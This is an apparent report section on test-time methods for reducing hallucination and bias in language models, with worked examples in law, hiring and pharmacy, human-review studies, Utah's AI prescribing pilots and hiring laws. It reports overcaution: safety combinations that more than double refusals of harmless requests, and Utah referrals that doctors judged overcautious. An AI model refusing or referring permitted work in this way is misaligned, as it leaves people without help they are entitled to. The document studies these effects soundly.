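Reducing bias can also make a model less truthful. Spectral editing for bias raised Mistral-7B's BBQ accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3%, but it clearly damaged the model in other ways. TruthfulQA fell from 48.7% to 41.9%, the conversation rating fell from 8.2 to 5.1, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. The benefit is doubtful because the BBQ gain is only 26 questions in 1,000, and treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 5 percentage points. The edit was also built from BBQ training questions, so even a real gain would be weak evidence that it reduces discrimination in hiring or lending.

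With the same settings, LLaMA3-8B's BBQ accuracy fell by 11 points and its conversation rating dropped from 7.50 to 1.01, almost the lowest possible. Si and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own tuning.

The truthfulness version lowered LLaMA3-70B's conversation rating to 1.00, but the model's scores on TruthfulQA, BBQ and MMLU all stayed within about 2 points of the original. Someone who ran only multiple-choice tests would not have noticed that the model could no longer write a usable answer.

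*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three small models and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and target. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested each method at one fixed setting, as a deployer might use it, and concluded that their reliability in practice is often overestimated.

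### Combining methods

Si and colleagues tested eight combinations, only on LLaMA2-7B. Each used one change to the prompt, one spectral edit and one change to the token scores. Some combinations improved safety and truthfulness, and others improved truthfulness and BBQ accuracy. The table shows four of the eight.

| Combination | TruthfulQA | BBQ accuracy | Harmless requests refused | Conversation rating |
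|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 46.1% | 40% | 6.96 |
| Safety prompt, truthfulness edit, DoLa | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% | 6.20 |
| Intention Analysis, truthfulness edit, ROSE | 41.4% | 35.8% | 81% | 6.34 |
| Safety prompt, bias edit, ROSE | 35.9% | 47.1% | 42% | 1.89 |
| Safety prompt, bias edit, DoLa | 23.0% | 9.5% | 30% | 1.00 |

Si and colleagues consider the combination of the safety prompt, the truthfulness edit and DoLa the best overall, but it more than doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless requests. The test uses requests that tend to trigger refusals, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, but a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses all day might still find the assistant useless.

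The effects of separate methods don't always add up. For that combination, adding the changes from each part alone predicts a BBQ accuracy of 43.4%, close to the actual 42.9%. For the last row, the same sum predicts 45.4%, but the actual accuracy was 9.5%, even though two of the three parts had slightly raised it when used alone. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would get about 33%, so the model was probably writing text that seldom contained an answer. A deployer therefore has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

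Combining filters also increases the number of good answers they spoil. If two filters each alter 5% of acceptable answers, together they can alter up to 10%. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe a way to limit this for safety. At each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the software blocks any token that would take this probability below a threshold *c*. If the model would give a safe answer to every prompt with probability *p*, the share of safe answers that the filter alters is at most

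*c* ÷ (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

With *p* at 95%, a threshold of 0.2 gives a limit of 1.3%, and 0.5 gives 5.3%. The formula assumes exact probabilities, so in practice the researchers choose the threshold using a separate set of safe answers. The difficult part of applying the same idea to hallucination would be getting a classifier that can predict whether an unfinished answer will be false.

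### Evidence that both can improve

Truthfulness and BBQ scores can improve together. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains separate steering vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, with a gate that sets how much of each to apply to each token. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged but uses gradients to learn the vectors, so Si and colleagues' definition excludes it. Worked examples in the prompt, which need only a text interface, also raised accuracy, to 55.3% on TruthfulQA and 56.5% on BBQ.

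Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that an edit's strength can determine whether it helps. They searched for the range of strengths over which each edit's effect grew steadily. They then set each activation's position along the direction to a target value, much as the midpoint edit does for race and gender, rather than shifting every activation by the same amount. They also separated overlapping directions so that changing one trait would disturb the others less.

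| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary steering, strength not calibrated | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| Calibrated target values, directions separated | 78.5% | 69.5% |

Some of the failures in Si and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from default settings rather than a conflict between the two aims. But these gains were measured on multiple-choice questions, and the spectral edit on LLaMA3-70B showed that such questions can reveal little about written answers.

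The test set-up can also affect scores more than the method does. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Si and colleagues call LLaMA3-8B, scored 59.5% on BBQ in this study and 83.7% in theirs, before either team modified the model. This 24-point difference is larger than any BBQ gain in the three studies, so comparing scores from different papers is not a reliable way to rank methods.

A prompt is sensible to try first, even with open weights. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring how well each brought out a chosen concept and how much it harmed language quality, general ability, safety, and BBQ and TruthfulQA results. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without doing more harm overall. This evidence is indirect because most of the target concepts were unrelated to truth or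 fairness. Side effects often grew when the questions were not in English. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods made answers less relevant in the four other languages than they did in English, which matters to a clinic with multilingual patients.

### Running costs

Si and colleagues also timed each method on open-ended questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the time per token written.

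| Method on LLaMA2-7B | Seconds per answer | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 86 | 324 | 1.0 |
| Goal Prioritization | 8.2 | 896 | 240 | 1.3 |
| Spectral editing for bias | 13.1 | 86 | 463 | 1.1 |
| DoLa | 10.4 | 86 | 237 | 1.6 |
| ROSE | 19.3 | 410 | 356 | 2.0 |

ROSE takes about twice as long because it makes two predictions for every token. On LLaMA3-70B, the time per answer rose from 32.6 to 68.6 seconds. DoLa's total time looks modest only because its answers were shorter. It was about 65% slower per token, whereas its developers reported 1% to 8%. The difference may be due to software or hardware. The bias edit took longer mainly because the model wrote longer answers, which were also much worse.

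Running time also predicts cost poorly when a vendor charges by the token. Goal Prioritization was slightly faster than using no method but needed ten times as much input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, each answer would cost about 23% more than with no method.

The amount of extra computation per error prevented is a more useful figure. The agreement check on Grok 4, for instance, took about six extra model calls for each wrong answer it removed, and it also removed some right ones. The check is well worth using for a filing deadline, but probably not for restaurant recommendations.

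### Fault first, then access, then cost

It is better to collect faulty outputs and identify the fault before choosing a method. Si and colleagues instead advise deployers to begin with the access they have to the model. Access does rule out many options, but starting there encourages people to apply whatever method is available, such as a sternly worded prompt when the problem is a missing document.

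| Fault | How to recognise it | With a text interface | With token scores or open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing | Adding the verified passage by hand corrects the answer | Improve the search or the collection | No editing method can supply the fact |
| Evidence ignored | The answer contradicts a correct passage in the prompt | Remove distracting passages, move the key one, ask for a quotation | Context-aware decoding |
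| Claim unsupported | The cited source is real but doesn't back the sentence | Check each claim against its source | A probe to choose which claims to check first |
| Forced guess | No source settles the question, and repeated answers disagree | Let the system decline, and make it decline when answers disagree | A calibrated confidence threshold |
| Attribute used directly | Changing only the name or label changes decisions | Redact it with separate software, or ask a copy that hasn't seen it | The midpoint edit |
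| Proxy used | Decisions still change with a college or club after redaction | Replace the detail with the job-related fact it contains | The midpoint edit, tested with the proxy as the only clue |

Once the fault is clear, the deployer can rule out methods that need more access than it has, then compare the rest by cost per error prevented. It should add one method at a time and, after each change, rerun the tests for hallucination and discrimination along with some written tasks. If no affordable method corrects the fault, the deployer shouldn't use the model for that task.

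### A legal research tool

Suppose a law firm rents a research tool that it can reach only through a text interface. It checks 200 answers and finds 40 faulty ones. In 20 of these, the search missed the governing decision. In 8, the tool found the decision but misread it. In 9, a citation did not support its sentence. In the other 3, the tool answered a question that no authority had settled.

Half of the faults come from missing facts, so the firm should start by improving the search. If a better search finds 15 of the 20 missing decisions and the tool reads 12 of those correctly, the number of faulty answers falls from 40 to 28.

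The next step is to have another model check each cited sentence against its source. If each answer has six such sentences, 200 answers need 1,200 checks. If these catch 12 of the remaining 28 faults, that is 100 checks per fault caught, which still costs much less than a court sanction.

The firm should set the rule for when the tool declines to answer last, because improving the search changes which questions the tool can answer. It should also count how many complete, useful answers remain, since a strict prompt, a claim checker and a rule for declining can each remove good material.

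ROSE and steering aren't available through this interface, and neither could supply the missing decisions anyway.

### A résumé screener

Suppose an employer rents a model that scores résumés against a job description. Changing only the names produces a gap of 4 percentage points, so the model is directly using the attribute that the names signal. The employer's software can remove names and pronouns before sending the file to the model. The gap then disappears, but only because the two résumés in each test pair are now identical.

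The employer then varies colleges and clubs on the redacted résumés and finds a gap of 3 points, which suggests that the model is using a proxy. The employer can replace the college with the degree and subject, and "captain of the women's football team" with "captain of a sports team", which keeps the evidence of leadership. The midpoint edit would require switching to an open-weight model, repeating every test and resetting the cut-off. A long instruction about fairness is easier to add, but it could disrupt the scoring as Goal Prioritization disrupted performance on MMLU, so the employer should check that strong candidates still score well.

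Running a second version of every résumé would add 5,000 model calls for 5,000 applicants. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired audits, a test that can detect a 2-point gap needs about 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 calls. It needs repeating only when the model, prompt or settings change.

The screener can also get facts wrong, for instance by reporting that an applicant lacks a licence listed on the second page. Requiring it to quote the line that supports each judgment makes such errors easier to catch. The quotations must come from the redacted résumé, though, or they will show the recruiter the college and club that the employer removed.

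Letting the tool decline to score unclear résumés is meant to prevent guessing, but it can create a new disparity. If the tool declines to score 12% of applicants with foreign degrees and 4% of the others, and unscored applications go to the bottom of the pile, applicants with foreign degrees are put at a disadvantage. The employer needs to compare both scores and rates of declining across groups, and give unscored applicants the same chance of an interview as scored ones.

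## Human review and testing before and after release

Even if a method halves a system's errors, the system may still be too dangerous for its task. Deployers therefore need to run an acceptance test before release to check whether the whole system, including the people who review its output, meets standards they set in advance.

### The acceptance test

The test cases should be a random sample of recent ones from the setting where the system will work. A hand-picked sample tends to leave out the incomplete records and badly scanned pages that cause trouble later. Experts should write down the right answers before they see any output. The deployer then runs every case twice, once with the method and once without, using the same model version and settings. Graders shouldn't know which run produced each answer.

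Suppose a hospital tests its pharmacy assistant on 1,000 real questions, with and without a checker that withholds unsupported answers. Before the test, the hospital's clinicians assign 1 point to a minor error, 10 points to an error that would require treatment, and 100 points to one that could kill or permanently injure a patient.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 900 |
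| Minor errors | 60 | 20 |
| Moderate errors | 15 | 8 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 3 |
| Errors among answered questions | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Harm points from errors | 410 | 400 |

The checker removes 60% of the errors but hardly changes the total harm, because most of the errors it removes are minor. Declining to answer also causes harm, since a pharmacist has to look up the answer while the patient waits. If each delay counts as half a point of harm, the 100 declined questions bring the total with the checker to 450, and the hospital would be better off without it.

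That conclusion depends on the weights. If a severe error counts for 30 points instead of 100, the totals are 270 without the checker and 240 with it, including the delays. The conclusion also depends on a difference between two severe errors and three, which could easily be chance. The hospital should therefore add a separate set of questions about dangerous drugs and doses, and report those results separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

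Averages can hide a problem that affects one group, as when a résumé screener returns no score more often for applicants with foreign degrees than for other applicants. The test report should therefore give coverage, errors and harm for each group, along with the results of a counterfactual-pair audit.

### What a test without errors shows

A small test can make a system look safer than it is. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 cases,

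(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases with no errors | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a test of 300 cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that handles 20,000 questions a year would see 200 errors. A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit is much higher for a subgroup. If 30 of the 300 cases involve patients over 85 and the test finds no errors among them, the error rate for those patients could still be almost 10%.

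The calculation also assumes that nobody has tuned the system to the test. If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same 300 cases until all of them pass, the final score mostly shows that they fixed those cases. The deployer should keep a set of cases that the engineers never see.

### People who follow wrong advice

Many deployers rely on a human reviewer to catch the system's errors. Reviewers also make mistakes, and their judgment isn't independent of the system's because they can see its answer while they decide.

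Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this in hiring. They had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, in 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Names and membership of student or heritage groups signalled race, and the researchers had checked that the competing work histories were about equally good. Participants worked without AI advice and with advice that was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, and based the moderate level on preferences they had measured in real language models.

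People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time, whether the advice fitted common racial stereotypes or contradicted them. The severely biased AI favoured the same group every time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) notes that people may therefore have noticed the bias without correcting for most of it. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%, far too little to cancel the effect of the biased advice.

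The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little besides the advice to go on. They might have resisted more if the AI had rejected someone who was plainly better. All the candidates were men, and nobody actually got or lost a job. But choosing among similar applicants is a large part of real screening. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules that only call for a human in the process are not enough.

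Doctors are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
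|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists would make these errors with a real product. They do show that expertise makes the errors less common but doesn't eliminate them.

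*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports similar results from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. People defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help, and some increase trust in wrong recommendations. A link to the exact passage in a drug label is therefore likely to be more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of reasoning from the model.

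Good advice from a model doesn't guarantee that doctors make good decisions. In a 2024 randomised trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI.

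The benefit also depends on who uses the model. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with the staff who will review its output, because it can't work out their combined performance from their separate scores.

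### Measuring the reviewers

Reviewers, like a model checking its own draft, can introduce errors into correct outputs. If they catch 60% of errors and introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs, they reduce a 5% error rate to about 3%. But if a better system has a 1% error rate, the same reviewers raise it to about 1.4%. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are dangerous and the ones they introduce are trivial, so the harm weights matter here too.

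A deployer can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors among the outputs they check, while blocking the planted ones from reaching a patient or a court. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, because if reviewers catch 12, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The deployer should plant different kinds of error, because a reviewer who spots an invented case may miss a real case that the brief misdescribes, as happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

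Reviewers' rate of agreement with a system is a poor substitute for this measurement. A doctor who approves 98% of recommendations may be confirming that they are right or just following them, as the radiologists did. To tell these apart, some doctors should decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. Two doctors should also decide some of the same cases independently. If doctors agree with each other only 90% of the time, requiring 98% agreement with the system would reward deference instead of accuracy.

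### Staged review in Utah

Utah is using staged human review to decide how much independence to give AI systems that prescribe medicine. The state can temporarily waive some of its own rules for a company that agrees to a safety plan and reports its results. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that Nolla Health had won approval for a system that writes new acne prescriptions. It treats adults, offers no oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

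1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

Using facial photographs and structured medical data, the system chooses only from preapproved treatments, so it can't invent a drug but can still choose the wrong one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If doctors disagreed with 4% of recommendations in the second stage, and each patient received one prescription, about 20 patients would get a prescription that a doctor would have changed, and a later review could correct it only after it was issued.

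The first stage is also small for a safety test. Even if none of 100 patients received a harmful prescription, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could be as high as 3%. If 10 of those patients had dark skin, the rate for patients with dark skin could be as high as 26%, which matters because the system reads photographs. In the third stage, the sample size determines how quickly anyone notices a problem. If a doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 was seriously wrong, the doctor would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any such error in four weeks. A deployer using random samples should also review every complaint and every side effect patients report.

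In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

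TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about 6 that a doctor wanted to look into further and referred about 9 that it could have handled.

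The state had Doctronic rate each disagreement for medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that early ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark, but knowing the AI's recommendation may have influenced them.

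A third pilot, for renewals of psychiatric medicines by a company called Legion, has numerical pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests, which doctors review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% in the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. To pass the first stage, the system can have at most 4 disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a rate of 98.5% would fail about a third of the time. The weaker system would almost certainly fail the second stage, but only after it had begun issuing prescriptions that no doctor had reviewed beforehand.

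Utah also tests systems before patients use them. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies supply a working demonstration that the state can attack. If the product includes generative AI, they also list the cases they used in their own attacks. In Doctronic's case, an outside team found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Such attacks complement a random sample of ordinary cases, which may contain no hostile users.

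### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to the model version that was tested. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well scores carry over from one release to the next. It compares three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 questions per test and three prompt formats.

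Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between releases, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone under a simple model with no real change. Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were drops. In two of the lines, the results for one release were a poor guide to the results for the next.

| Model line and test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
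| Qwen, BBQ | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

Someone who approved the second Qwen model and then upgraded would have seen scores fall by more than 20 points on both tests. Upgrading to the third generation of Gemma appeared to improve fairness greatly, but truthfulness fell. These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were non-standard versions, so the size of the changes may not carry over to a large commercial model. A new generation also changes a model more than a routine update would. The audit still gives good reason to retest after an upgrade.

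Test-time methods are another reason to retest when the model changes, because engineers often fit them to one model. With a new model, a confidence threshold can be too loose or a steering vector can point in the wrong direction. The deployer should recalibrate the method, then rerun the acceptance test with and without it, since the new model may no longer need it.

An update can introduce new errors even when average accuracy barely changes. Suppose it corrects 30 wrong answers in a 1,000-case test but gets 25 wrong that used to be right. Accuracy rises by only half a point, and someone should read all 25 new errors before the update goes live. If the vendor allows it, the deployer can also run both versions for a few weeks and compare their answers on live cases, while staff act only on the old version's output.

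Changes to prompts, document collections and cut-off scores need the same treatment, as does any new use. Commenting on the Doctronic pilot in TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original product received. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla partly guards against this by requiring every party to sign any change to the approved plan. A hospital or employer can put a similar clause in its contract and require notice before the vendor replaces the model.

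### What the law requires

Courts have begun to write verification into their rules. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida decided on May 28 that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15 and applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a court can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

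The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. The court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because these differed from court to court. Buying a tool with a low hallucination rate doesn't satisfy the rule, so someone at the firm still has to open and read each cited case, as UNC Law Library recommends.

In medicine, Utah's waivers cover only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises unanswered questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission. The agreement doesn't shield Nolla from patients' claims either, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service.

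Hiring rules vary more, and lawmakers have moved several of their start dates. The EU AI Act classes systems for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk (*BiasLab*, 2026). It requires employers that use them to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Colorado's legislature moved the start of its 2024 law on high-risk AI from February to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers there have also sought to change its substance. Employers in either place need to check the current official text before planning around these dates.

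California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. If an applicant sues, the employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence. Separate California privacy rules, as adopted in 2025, give businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions until January 1, 2027 to meet requirements for notice, access and opting out.

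New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, and the law does not set a passing score.
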